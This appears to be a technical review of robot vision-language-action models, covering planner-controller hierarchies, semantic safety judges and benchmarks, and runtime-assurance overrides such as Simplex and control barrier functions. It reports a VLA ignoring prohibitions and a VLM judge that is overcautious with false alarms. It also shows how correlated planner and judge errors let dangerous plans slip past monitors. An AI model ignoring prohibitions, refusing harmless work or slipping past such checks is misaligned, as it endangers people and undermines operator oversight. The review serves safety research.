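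Recordings of play contain no reasoning, so the team had a larger model, Gemini Pro, write reasoning and dialogue to fit a small set of good recordings. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose outcome a program could check. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", the agent reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked there. The flat robot policy did very badly on this kind of indirect instruction.

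SIMA 2 roughly doubled its predecessor's success rate and came close to that of experienced human players in the games it had trained on. Without this training, Gemini Flash-Lite completed only 3.2% of the tasks and Gemini Pro only 7.0%, so a planner's general knowledge does not replace a controller.

The SIMA Team describes the training's effect on Gemini's other abilities as minor. After all the training, the model scored 8.4% lower than the original on a programming test, 15.4% lower on a mathematics test and 19.5% lower on a science test, each as a share of the original score. A loss of nearly a fifth in science is not trivial, but it is far smaller than the collapse that Yu and colleagues found. The team considers the mixture of old and new data crucial to limiting the losses.

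Even so, the team then added Gemini Pro as a planner. It processed the recent video at intervals, gave SIMA 2 instructions in ordinary language and wrote a summary to use as memory. Together, the two models built a campfire by following a complicated diagram. The team says it added the planner because the agent has to react quickly, so they had used Flash-Lite, which is generally less capable than Pro. They offer demonstrations instead of success rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown. SIMA 2 shows that one network can reason, talk and act with reasonable success, but its developers still found a use for a slower, more capable model.

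### From π0.5 to π0.7

π0.5 plans and acts within what *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) calls "a single inference chain", and it shows that forgetting can be selective. The model did very badly on general questions about photographs, yet Physical Intelligence had trained it to name the next subtask, and it could still do that.

Physical Intelligence's newer system, π0.7, has more parts. Dated April 2026, it is the most recent numbered model on the company's list of releases, though in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) the company offers developers its "latest model" without giving it a number. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a VLA with about five billion parameters that can take its subtasks from a separate planner with the same architecture. A third model can generate an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, such as a gripper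 closed around the handle of a fridge. Physical Intelligence built this model from an image generator with 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as the VLA has.

The three models run in parallel. The controller uses the newest instruction and picture available, so it never has to wait for the other two models. The picture model starts a new picture when the instruction changes or after four seconds. π0.7 with its planner counts as a layered agent, although the planner and the controller are closely related models.

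Ai and colleagues also provide the best evidence on whether length alone makes a task too hard for a single network. When told only to take out the trash, π0.7 could complete all the many steps because its training data included similar recordings. It failed when told to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the team had not collected recordings, but it could do the steps when a person talked it through them with instructions like "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The controller could make the movements but had not learned the sequence, so length was less of a problem than unfamiliarity.

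The next step in that experiment is a good argument for a separate planner. Ai and colleagues used the spoken instructions to train a planner, which then directed the controller without a person. Across five unfamiliar tasks, the planner did roughly as well as the human coach, and training it required no new recordings of movements. Spoken instructions are much easier to collect than demonstrations by a person operating a robot, and a layered design lets a team use them to teach a new task. Physical Intelligence's earlier models could not benefit in the same way because they followed the coaching poorly, which is consistent with Hu and colleagues' findings on steerability.

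It is unclear how unfamiliar the tasks were. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that their dataset is too large for them to rule out related skills in it, and similar appliances appeared in videos of people and in recordings from outside the company.

### Dividing a movement instead of a task

The planners described so far all divide a task into steps. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), from Beihang University and the robotics company AgiBot, divides each movement into a coarse part and a fine part. A slow VLM predicts roughly where the arm should go, and a faster network with its own view of the scene works out the exact motion.

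The coarse part is a number for each direction of movement. If a is the intended movement, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the slow model has to predict the bin

y = ⌊(a + 1)/2 × N⌋

where N is the number of bins and the brackets mean rounding down. With ten bins, a movement of 0.37 falls in bin 6, which covers everything from 0.2 to 0.4. With two bins, the slow model can only distinguish backwards from forwards. With 100, it has to specify the movement almost exactly, and little remains for the fast network.

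Wei and colleagues tried four values on LIBERO:

| Number of bins | Average success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 79.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% |
| 50 | 94.9% |
| 100 | 93.9% |

An intermediate division worked best, including in a version where the fast network had no camera input of its own. Wei and colleagues attribute this to a balance in which ten bins give each network a problem of manageable difficulty. The explanation is plausible, but four values are too few to locate the peak precisely. The low score for two bins also comes mostly from one of the four groups of tasks, where success dropped to 38.6%. Because the bins describe movements, the result doesn't show how detailed a planner's instructions should be or how many layers a robot should have.

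Wei and colleagues also compared the coarse-to-fine method with a single network that predicted movements directly. With the same number of trainable parameters, the single network succeeded 88.3% of the time and the coarse-to-fine method 95.1%. The full system, which adds the separate camera input, took 122 milliseconds per prediction on average, against 220 for the single network, because the slow model ran only for every second prediction. This is good evidence that dividing the work made learning easier for this model, but weaker evidence against single networks in general, because π0.5 scored 96.9% on the same tasks in their own comparison.

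A system can run at two speeds without two fully separate networks. Fast-in-Slow, a 2025 design by Chen and colleagues, places the fast policy inside the slow VLM, so the two share weights. Wei and colleagues object that the shared weights must represent both the meaning of the scene and the fine details of its geometry. In their own system, giving the fast network a separate image encoder raised success from 95.1% to 97.2%. Adding the same encoder to the undivided network lowered success slightly, from 88.3% to 87.0%, so the benefit of a separate encoder depends on the rest of the design. Wei and colleagues did not test Fast-in-Slow itself, and a two-point gain may not justify a second encoder on a robot with limited computing power.

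### Would a perfect controller need a planner?

Hu and colleagues concede that hierarchy would be "almost meaningless" for a perfect VLA, since it could complete any task directly. They think it more realistic that controllers will become very reliable at short instructions but still be unable to manage long or indirect ones.

To imitate that future, they replaced the VLA with a hand-written program with access to the simulator's internal information. It carried out short commands almost perfectly if it could find the right verbs and nouns in them, and otherwise did nothing. With this controller, the full hierarchy succeeded about 95% of the time on a set of difficult long tasks. Simpler versions did worse, in some cases falling to nearly zero.

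So a better controller can make the planner more important, because once movements seldom fail, most of the remaining failures come from bad instructions. The test exaggerates this effect because its program does nothing unless it recognizes the words, while a modern VLA will usually attempt something sensible if the planner writes "grab the mug" instead of "pick up the mug". Some of the drop towards zero must come from this strictness about wording. The program was also built without any ability to plan, so the experiment can't show whether future controllers will learn to.

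SIMA 2 and π0.7 give some reason to doubt that assumption. SIMA 2 interpreted indirect requests, and π0.7 carried out long tasks that resembled its training data. Both still did more with a planner, because SIMA 2 had to be small enough to react in time and π0.7's training data didn't cover every task. Faster computers would reduce the size constraint and more data would fill some of the gaps in training, but neither problem is close to disappearing for a robot that has to work in any kitchen.

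"Perfect" here means only that the VLA completes the task. Such a VLA would also complete harmful requests, so it would remove the need for a planner, but the system would still need a component that can refuse them.

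## Using a language-capable model to judge whether an action is safe

A robot can pour water or bleach into a mug with the same movement. The joint angles, speeds and distances to nearby objects can all match, so a program that checks only those quantities can't distinguish the two actions. A list of dangerous objects wouldn't be enough either, because a robot may need to pour bleach into a mop bucket, and even plain water is dangerous over a power strip. The danger depends on what the robot pours, where the liquid goes and who might drink it, so detecting the danger takes some knowledge of what these things are.

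Although a VLA usually starts out as a VLM, it may not apply such knowledge by itself, or even obey a prohibition. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, tested OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, in a simulated scene with ten possible tasks. When told not to do one of them, such as putting the bowl on the stove, it did that task anyway in 79% of 120 trials, about as often as it completed tasks it was plainly told to do (78%). In the other trials with a prohibition it got stuck, as it did whenever it failed at a plain instruction.

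A simple classifier could perfectly detect the word "not" in an early layer of the network, but the word had no measurable effect on what the robot did. This result comes from a single VLA tuned on ten instructions, none of which contained a negation, so other VLAs may do better. Srivastava and Aqlan conclude that a system built on such a model should enforce prohibitions outside the instruction, which is a good argument for a semantic safety check with its own authority.

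### Before the task, before each step and during the movement

Suppose someone asks the kitchen robot to fill a cup and give it to the child. A check on the request before the task starts would catch "fill the cup with bleach", but it would pass this request because nothing in the wording is dangerous. If the planner's next instruction is "fill the cup from the white bottle", a check on that subtask can also use the camera image, and can reject the step if the image shows that the bottle contains bleach. Once the robot is pouring, only a check on new images could catch something nobody planned for, such as the child climbing onto the counter. This check has more information than the earlier two but less time to run.

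An early version of the pre-task check was a written list of rules. Google DeepMind's AutoRT (2024) had language models propose tasks for a fleet of robots and screened the proposals against a "robot constitution". Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics inspired the constitution, according to Pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*. Its rules excluded, among other things, tasks involving people, animals or sharp objects. People can easily read and change such rules, but broad ones rule out a lot of useful work, such as clearing the many dinner tables that have knives on them.

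The Gemini Robotics planner, which sends the VLA its instructions, now judges safety with fewer fixed exclusions. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes a model that reasons about safety before acting and triggers lower-level systems, such as collision avoidance, when needed. For example, it can assess whether a box is too heavy before asking the arm to lift it. The July 2026 planner, ER 2, can also intervene during a movement. Hansen and Xu report that it stopped a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and resumed only once the area was clear. This gives it more authority than a planner that only selects subtasks, but it can stop the robot only as fast as it can process the video.

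### What ASIMOV measures

Google DeepMind tests this kind of judgement with the ASIMOV benchmarks. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) introduced the second version, ASIMOV-2.0, in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* They built it from reports of real injuries treated in about 100 American emergency departments. In one case, a three-year-old had taken a pill from a grandmother's pill case. A model turned the reports into short scenarios and proposed an action for each, such as telling the grandmother at once. Human raters then answered questions about the likely injury, its severity and the effect of the action. Jindal and colleagues dropped the scenarios on which the raters disagreed, which left 319 text scenarios.

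The second part of the benchmark uses 287 generated videos of situations that turn dangerous, and the model has to identify the last moment when someone could have prevented the injury. The third part has 164 images, each paired with a limit on the robot, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm. The model has to point to the objects the robot can handle, and pointing to even one object that breaks the limit counts as a violation.

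| Task | Scores in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likeliest injury, from text | 92.3% correct, average of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Recognize whether the risk is severe, from text | 88.7% correct, average of the same three |
| Judge the effect of an action on the risk | 74% correct, best model |
| Judge how severe the risk is after the action | 66% correct, best model |
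| Find the last moment to intervene, from video | Off by 0.75 seconds on average, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Respect the robot's physical limits, from images | Violations in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were good at recognizing a danger already described in words but considerably worse at judging actions, which is what a safety check has to do. A safety check also works from camera images, and the models recognized risks less accurately on video than in text, with a gap of 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. The timing question was probably easier than the real job because the model answered it about a finished video, while a robot has to decide before the accident.

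More reasoning helped all the models, including the small, fast ones that a robot could run on board. Jindal and colleagues also trained models on examples of reasoning about a robot's limits, and these outscored every other model they tested. But the extra reasoning that makes a check more accurate also delays it.

These scores are over a year old. TechRound's *Robots that understand the world are coming* reports that a later Google planner, ER 1.6, beat Gemini 3.0 Flash by six to ten percentage points on safety tests that included identifying hazards from injury reports. According to Hansen and Xu, ER 2 then did better than ER 1.6 and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. Even so, Google DeepMind asks users in the planner's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work such as healthcare or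 transport.

The newest version, ASIMOV-Agentic, shifts from asking a model questions towards testing its decisions. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals* page, it tests whether a model that directs a robot recognizes impossible tasks, asks for help, refuses tasks that break operating limits, and triggers a protective stop when hardware fails or a person comes too close. Asking for help matters for safety because many dangerous actions start as misunderstandings, and asking which bottle to use takes a few seconds.

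### Matched scenes in HazardArena

A robot that fails to put a fork into a power strip may have recognized the danger, or it may just have dropped the fork. *HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) separates these explanations by pairing each dangerous scene with a harmless one. The two scenes share the same type of movement, starting conditions and room, and differ only in the objects that determine the risk and the words that name them in the instruction. In one pair, the task is to place a power bank on a tray in the safe scene and on a cooktop in the dangerous one. If the robot completes both tasks, clumsiness cannot explain its behaviour.

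The benchmark has 51 risky situations covering electrical, fire, chemical, food, personal, property and privacy hazards. Chen and colleagues based these seven categories partly on Google DeepMind's AutoRT report. For the main experiment, they trained four VLAs only on 1,000 demonstrations of ten safe tasks, then tested them on both twins.

They also recorded how far each attempt got. An attempt "commits" when the gripper or the object reaches a position where harm is imminent, such as when a fork is just above a socket. The measure is deliberately strict, because it counts a robot that completes the dangerous movement even after losing its grip on the object. It is therefore a better measure of how far the robot went towards causing harm than of how much harm it would have done.

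Physical Intelligence's π0, the most capable of the four VLAs, had these results on six tasks:

| Dangerous version of the task | Committed, safe | Committed, dangerous | Completed, safe | Completed, dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal utensil into a socket | 78% | 80% | 47% | 44% |
| Pill or battery into a drinking glass | 62% | 60% | 33% | 34% |
| Harmful item into a dog's bowl | 65% | 72% | 36% | 29% |
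| Liquid onto electronics | 60% | 42% | 24% | 18% |
| Valuables into the bin | 39% | 45% | 28% | 25% |
| Egg into a microwave | 35% | 11% | 18% | 7% |

π0 completed an average of 31% of the safe versions and 26% of the dangerous ones across the six tasks. The main exception to this small difference is the egg, where the larger drop might reflect some sense of danger, but an egg may also be harder to hold.

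Training made the robots better at dangerous tasks as well as safe ones, so a more skilful controller needs a better safety check. Early in training, π0 completed the safe version of the socket task 8% of the time and the dangerous version 2% of the time. By the end, it completed them 47% and 44% of the time. Nobody had shown it a dangerous insertion, but the insertion skill it had learned also worked for dangerous ones. A test with a real arm, using unpowered sockets and a soft mannequin in place of a baby, gave the same general result.

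### What an external judge caught

Chen and colleagues then put a separate judge between π0 and the robot. They used Qwen3-VL-32B, a VLM from Alibaba, without training it for the job. The system works as follows:

1. At the start of the task, the judge receives the instruction, a camera image and a short description of the intended interaction, such as "pour" or "insert".
2. It returns a risk score between 0 and 1, a decision to allow or freeze, and a brief reason.
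3. If the decision is to allow, the controller's actions pass through unchanged.
4. If the decision is to freeze, the system replaces the next action with a command to hold still, and may also open the gripper.
5. About every 20 control steps, the system queries the judge again with a new image, while the robot carries on under the previous decision.

The system enforces the decision before the robot commits to an action, because stopping later can be physically unstable. Opening the gripper is reasonable when the robot is holding a fork near a socket, but less so when it is holding an open bottle of bleach. The system also needs a description of the interaction. In a layered robot, the planner's instruction could supply it, but a robot with a single flat policy would have to get it from somewhere else.

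The judge's performance varied widely by type of hazard. It caught most electrical and privacy hazards, and gave a metal utensil near a power strip a risk score of 1.00. It missed a good share of food contamination hazards. It missed all of the property hazards, so it would let the robot throw a gold ring or an ID card in the bin. Its risk score for discarding valuables was 0.10, and its output described the act as not harmful.

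The wording of the prompt may partly explain this. Chen and colleagues ask the model whether the next step "could cause harm", and a model could reasonably take that to mean injury. A prompt that mentioned property loss might work better. But then someone would have to think of every kind of loss in advance, which a general-purpose judge was supposed to make unnecessary.

In tests on six tasks, the judge reduced dangerous completions on several and mostly did not interfere with the safe versions. Hand-written rules did better, suppressing the dangerous versions and preserving success on the safe ones. One rule, for example, blocked any combination of a liquid, an electronic device and a pouring movement. But the rules had an unfair advantage, because the simulator correctly labelled every object and the rules covered exactly the hazards in the test. In a real kitchen, a model would first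 have to identify the objects, such as a white bottle containing bleach.

Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the VLA controller itself to refuse. They mixed the safe demonstrations with an equal number in which the robot received a dangerous instruction, approached the objects and then returned to its resting position. But the VLA relied on surface patterns, and the method broke down when safe and dangerous cases looked or sounded alike.

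### Slow answers and false alarms

The robot keeps moving while it waits for the judge's next answer. If an answer takes two seconds and the controller issues 20 actions a second, the robot carries out 40 actions before the answer about a given image arrives. This delay matters a great deal when a danger appears during the movement, but little for a fork and a socket that were both in view from the start, since the first query covers them.

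Even a VLM that answers once a second is slow for this purpose. Suppose it takes one image per second and needs one second to judge it. If a danger appears at a random moment, the next image comes half a second later on average, and the answer a second after that. By then, a bottle pouring 50 millilitres a second will have emptied 75 millilitres into the cup. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that a correct decision can be useless if computing it takes too long. ER 2 has a related difficulty with timing. Hansen and Xu report that it was off by 0.96 seconds on average when it had to find the video frame where a critical event occurred.

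A slow check can still be useful if it evaluates actions in advance. If the model assesses "pour from the white bottle" before the robot picks the bottle up, the check has several seconds to finish. When a child suddenly reaches towards the arm, the robot needs a simpler and faster check that measures distances.

Misread scenes are harder to fix with timing. HazardArena's judge gets one image, usually from the front, so it may be unable to tell whether a bottle with its label turned to the wall holds milk or bleach. Visible cues can also make it too cautious. It gave the most false alarms in fire scenes, where a flame in the image was often enough for it to stop a harmless task, and the presence of a baby also made it overcautious.

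False alarms add up because most of what a household robot does is harmless. Suppose 1% of its steps are dangerous, and a judge catches 90% of those but wrongly stops 5% of the others. In 1,000 steps, it would stop 9 dangerous ones and about 50 harmless ones. An owner who has to override the judge five times for every real danger may well stop reading its explanations or turn it off.

Asking the planner to be careful can also make it worse at its tasks. *IS-Bench* (2025) tests VLM planners on household tasks in which they have to notice and deal with hazards along the way. When the prompt told the models to reason about safety explicitly, Gemini 2.5 Pro took 62.9% of the necessary precautions, up from 30.3%, but GPT-4o's task success fell from 81.3% to 53.8%. A team that reported only the precautions taken would make its robot look better than it is.

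### When planner and judge make the same mistake

A judge is most useful when it catches what the planner misses. If the two come from the same base model, they may miss the same things.

Take 1,000 plans, each with a hidden hazard. The planner overlooks the hazard in a fraction p of them, and the judge, tested alone on all 1,000, overlooks it in a fraction q. The fraction that both miss is

P(both miss) = pq + ρ √(p(1 − p) q(1 − q))

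where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated, and for equal error rates it is 1 if they always coincide.

Suppose the planner and the judge each miss 10% of 1,000 dangerous plans. If their mistakes are unrelated, 10 plans get past both models. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 55 do. With a correlation of 1, 100 do, the same number the planner would have let through alone. The judge scores 90% on a safety benchmark in all three cases, so you can't tell from the score whether it catches nine-tenths of the dangerous plans the planner lets through or none of them.

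A less accurate judge can therefore be the better choice, and teams that select a judge by accuracy alone may choose the wrong one. A judge that misses 30% of hazards, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the planner's, would let 30 unsafe plans through. The more accurate judge would let 55 through if its mistakes had a correlation of 0.5 with the planner's.

The correlation has to be measured for each pair of models, but the property hazards in HazardArena suggest how it could become large. Hu and colleagues used a Qwen3-VL model as the planner in one of their layered robots, and Chen and colleagues used a model from the same family as their judge. A robot that used Qwen3-VL for both jobs could decide that the ring on the table is rubbish and then approve throwing it away. The same concern applies to Google's models. ER 2 is Gemini 3.5 Flash with additional training, so a developer who used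 Gemini 3.5 Flash to check ER 2's plans would be relying on two models trained on largely the same data.

Using a different company's model as the judge should help, but perhaps less than hoped, because companies train on much of the same internet. Giving the judge different information might make it more independent than changing the company would. Examples include a camera on the other side of the room, a scanner that reads barcodes on bottles, or the hand-written rules from HazardArena.

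### One model or two

The best argument for using one model to both plan and judge safety is that avoiding harm often requires a different plan. A judge with only a veto can stop the robot from putting a towel beside a lit burner, but only the planner can add a step to turn the burner off first. In *IS-Bench*, changing the prompt alone doubled Gemini 2.5 Pro's precautions. The planner also has the whole task in view, including steps that are harmless separately but dangerous together, and one model is cheaper and faster to run than two.

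That result is also some evidence that using two copies of one model could be worthwhile. Prompting the model to think about safety eliminated nearly half of its missed precautions without changing its weights, so it must have had the relevant knowledge and failed to apply it while planning. A second copy that is asked only whether a step is dangerous might catch many of these lapses. It would be much less useful where the model lacks the knowledge. For example, the HazardArena judge had no other task and still approved throwing away the ring.

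The existing safeguards that *RoboSafe* (2025) uses for comparison include ThinkSafe, a separate module that intercepts each action and evaluates its potential harm, and Poex, which adds safety rules to the planner's own prompt. Rules in the prompt can shape the whole plan, but nothing forces the planner to follow them. An intercepting module can stop an action regardless of the planner's reasoning. Developers can also test the module separately and keep it unchanged when they replace the planner.

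In Srivastava and Aqlan's experiments, OpenVLA followed a new instruction given mid-task in only 35% of 285 trials. If a planner detects the bleach and tells the controller to do something else, the controller may keep pouring. So the safety check needs a direct way to stop the action, even if the same model does the planning and the checking.

For a robot that works around people, the case for two models seems stronger, provided that the planner also reasons about safety. The planner can then find a safe way to do the task, and the judge can catch some of what it overlooks. But if the judge can send a rejected plan back for another attempt, as Kim and colleagues' decision gate can, a dangerous plan has more chances to get through. If the planner keeps proposing dangerous variants and the judge independently misses each with a probability of 10%, the chance that one gets through within five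 attempts is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%. The system should allow only one or two attempts before it asks a person.

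## Safety filters and fallback controllers that can override the policy

A fast distance check can protect people only if it can override both the planner and the controller. Engineers knew how to build such an override long before robots used VLAs. They wanted to build reliable machines with unreliable software, which is a different problem from the one that led Gat and Firby to three-layer architectures.

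### The Simplex architecture

*A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) applied the idea to industrial control, where a faulty upgrade can bring down a working system. Sha set out the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008), which Sha supervised, describes the resulting Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

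In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with sorting programs. Suppose a company has a fast sorting program that it can't prove correct and a slow one that it can. It lets the fast program rearrange the items, but not add or delete any. It then checks that the result is in order, which takes one pass through the list. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead, so the final output is always correct, however bad the fast program is.

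A motor command is harder to check, because nobody may be able to say in advance whether it is the right one. Simplex therefore applies a weaker test, which is whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. For a robot with a VLA as its advanced controller, one cycle runs like this:

1. The VLA proposes a command u.
2. A monitor uses a model of the robot's body to predict the next state, x′.
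3. The monitor checks whether x′ is in R, the set of states from which the fallback controller can keep the robot within its limits from then on.
4. If it is, u goes to the motors unchanged. If not, the fallback controller's command goes to the motors instead.

R excludes some states in which nothing has gone wrong yet, because no controller could prevent a failure from them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but no controller can prevent the crash. A monitor that waited for a violation would therefore always act too late to prevent it.

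If the robot starts in R, it stays in R, whatever the advanced controller commands. When the monitor lets a command through, it has already checked that the next state is in R. When the fallback controller takes over, the next state is also in R, because the engineers chose R so that the fallback controller never takes the robot out of it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

For simple machines, engineers can calculate R beforehand. For complicated ones, the monitor can simulate the fallback manoeuvre from x′ and check that it ends somewhere the machine can remain, such as at a standstill. If the fallback program can't find a safe manoeuvre from the new state, the machine carries out the last safe one the program found. Hobbs and colleagues point out that even the program proposing the manoeuvres then need not be reliable, as long as the check is reliable.

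Designers also have to decide when to return control to the advanced controller. If control returns as soon as the danger has passed, the two controllers may alternate rapidly, which wears out motors. RoboAssist, the surgical assistant, avoids this by keeping its supervisor in control until someone restarts the robot.

### How fast the last word has to come

For a robot on wheels, the test for R can be a single line of physics. A robot moving at speed v travels vτ during the delay τ before its brakes act. With a braking deceleration a, it then needs another v²/2a to stop, so it is recoverable only if the clear distance ahead is at least

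D = vτ + v²/2a

A robot moving at 1 m/s and braking at 2 m/s² travels 0.25 metres while it brakes. A collision stop with a delay of 0.05 seconds adds 0.05 metres, bringing the total to 0.30. Waiting one second for a model to respond adds 1 metre, bringing the total to 1.25. If a child steps out 0.8 metres ahead, the robot with the collision stop halts half a metre short of the child, while the robot waiting for the model hits the child at full speed before its brakes come on.

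A slow supervisor could still be safe if the robot moved slowly enough. Solving the formula for v gives the highest safe speed for a given clear distance:

| Delay | Distance needed at 1 m/s | Highest safe speed with 0.5 m clear |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.30 m | 1.3 m/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.50 m | 1.0 m/s |
| 1 s | 1.25 m | 0.45 m/s |

A robot that relied on the one-second model would therefore have to move at about a third of the speed all day to be ready for an event that almost never happens. The difference is larger when people are moving. If the child is walking towards the robot at 1 m/s, the distances at which the robot must react grow to 0.85 and 2.75 metres, and few kitchens have 2.75 metres of clear floor.

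The component that can override all the others during movement is usually the least abstract one, because it has to decide within hundredths of a second and the programs fast enough to do so use distances and speeds.

### Runtime assurance in aviation

Aviation engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal flight controller is complex and performs well in a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses the 747's control laws, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can handle.

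Hobbs and colleagues describe a case in which a safety system took over from a human pilot. In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

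Auto GCAS predicts the path its recovery manoeuvre would take and compares that path with a terrain map. It has only one manoeuvre, the roll and pull-up, although a path calculated for each case might work better. Engineers could test a single manoeuvre in advance, and pilots recognized it from their training.

The requirements for an automatic system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground were, in order of priority, to "do no harm", to "not interfere" and to prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt an automatic recovery or switch the system off, so a person still has more authority than the fallback. To find out when a recovery would count as interference, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly at the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. They then set the threshold at 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment to avoid the ground, because a recovery that starts later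 than that should not annoy an alert pilot. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably make pilots turn the system off.

An aircraft can also have a safety monitor at every level instead of a single safety layer on top. Hobbs and colleagues describe a design for an unmanned aircraft in which one monitor keeps the aircraft stable and others supervise the guidance commands, the waypoints and the assignment of missions. Each monitor has its own fallback and works at the same level of abstraction as the layer it supervises.

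When a system has several fallbacks, they can conflict. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted area, the manoeuvre that avoids the ground may take it over the boundary. One experimental system deals with the most critical danger first, even if this violates the other limit. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but Hobbs and colleagues say this costs a lot more to build.

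### What the guarantee depends on

Civil aviation's strictest safety requirements allow at most one failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't establish that a neural network meets this limit. To be 95% confident of such a rate, a team would need about three billion hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years of continuous operation. If the team then retrained the network, the earlier hours would no longer count.

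With Simplex, the team has to verify the monitor, the fallback controller and the switch, but not the network. These three parts can be small programs with a few equations. They also stay valid when the team replaces the network, which matters for VLAs because their developers release new versions every few months. This is the best argument for keeping the override separate from the policy, and it would hold even if a single network could plan and move well.

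Sha lists three properties that engineers have to verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple component, the simple component runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the engineers have assumed could occur. The first two are easy to violate on a robot. If the collision stop shares a processor with the VLA, a VLA that uses up all the memory could delay the stop, and the 0.05 seconds in the stopping test could become half a second.

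A monitor also depends on its sensors and can't protect a hand they don't detect. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and doesn't act if a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, it might otherwise roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground.

The model of the body must also be right. Suppose the stopping test assumes braking of 2 m/s², but the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 1 m/s². It then needs 0.55 metres to stop from 1 m/s, instead of the 0.30 metres the monitor allowed, and the safety proof no longer holds. Engineers can assume the weakest braking they consider possible, but the robot will then be slower than necessary on dry floors. Hobbs and colleagues warn that runtime assurance is meant to add to confidence in the main controller, not to replace it.

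### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch can be abrupt, since the robot may drive at full speed until the last recoverable moment and then brake as hard as it can. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the robot's state that is positive within the limits, zero at their edge and negative beyond them. The filter requires that

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a rate that the designer chooses. This means that h may fall quickly while it is large, but has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero. To qualify as a control barrier function, h must leave the robot at least one available command that satisfies the rule in every state within the limits. The filter then picks the command u that is closest to the requested one:

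minimize ‖u − u_requested‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

Suppose the robot has to stay 0.2 metres from an obstacle. Let d be the distance between them, h = d − 0.2, and γ = 2 per second. When the robot is 0.5 metres away, h is 0.3, so h may fall by no more than 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres per second. If the obstacle is standing still, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s. If the VLA requests 1.0 m/s, the filter reduces it to 0.6 m/s. At 0.3 metres the limit is 0.2 m/s, and at 0.2 metres it is zero. A request to move away passes unchanged at any distance.

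The calculation assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can't, the rule has to leave enough time for braking. A robot approaching at 1 m/s reaches the limit at 0.7 metres and must then brake at 2 m/s² to stay within it, which is the maximum braking available in the earlier example. At 1.5 m/s, it would need 3 m/s², so it would exceed the limit. Designers can lower γ, cap the speed, or include the speed in h. Hobbs and colleagues give an example of the last option, in which h includes the braking distance, so the barrier agrees with the stopping test.

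A larger γ makes the filter less cautious. Raising it from 2 to 10 would let a hand moving at 0.2 m/s get within 2 centimetres of the limit before the filter intervened, rather than 10 centimetres. The robot can then work in tighter spaces, but a small error in the measured distance is more dangerous.

### Shields

A robot that learns to avoid walls through reinforcement learning will normally hit some of them. Researchers use shields, which restrict the robot's choice of actions, to prevent this during training. A shield usually works with separate states and actions instead of continuous speeds. Given a list of the states and what each action could lead to, a program can build one as follows:

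1. Start with all the states that don't violate the requirement.
2. Remove any state in which every available action could lead outside the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then permits an action only if all its possible results are in the remaining set. That set is the counterpart of R.

Suppose a robot on a track can move 0, 1 or 2 cells per step and change its speed by only one cell per step. If it has just moved two cells and is now against a wall, it will crash because its next move has to be at least one cell. The procedure removes that state. The shield therefore forbids a two-cell move when only two free cells lie ahead, even though that move wouldn't itself cause a crash. It allows a one-cell move because the robot can stop on the next step.

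A shield can handle rules that are awkward to write as a distance, such as never opening the oven while the child gate is open. But the list of states grows very fast. An arm with seven joints, each with 100 possible positions, has 100⁷ = 10¹⁴ states, without counting its speed. A barrier function is therefore much more practical for arm movements.

### AEGIS

*Your Model Already Knows* (2026), which proposes a safety filter for VLAs, says barrier functions are fast to compute and change the robot's commands very little. But a barrier function needs the obstacle's position and shape as numbers, and a VLA works from images. AEGIS, which Hu, Liu and colleagues present in *VLSA* (2025), uses other models to supply those numbers.

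First, a VLM receives the instruction and a camera image and identifies the object most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detection model finds that object in the image. Depth measurements give a cloud of points for the object, and the program fits the smallest ellipsoid around them. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand. The barrier function is the distance between the two ellipsoids, and the filter adjusts each of the VLA's commands only as little as needed to keep that distance above zero.

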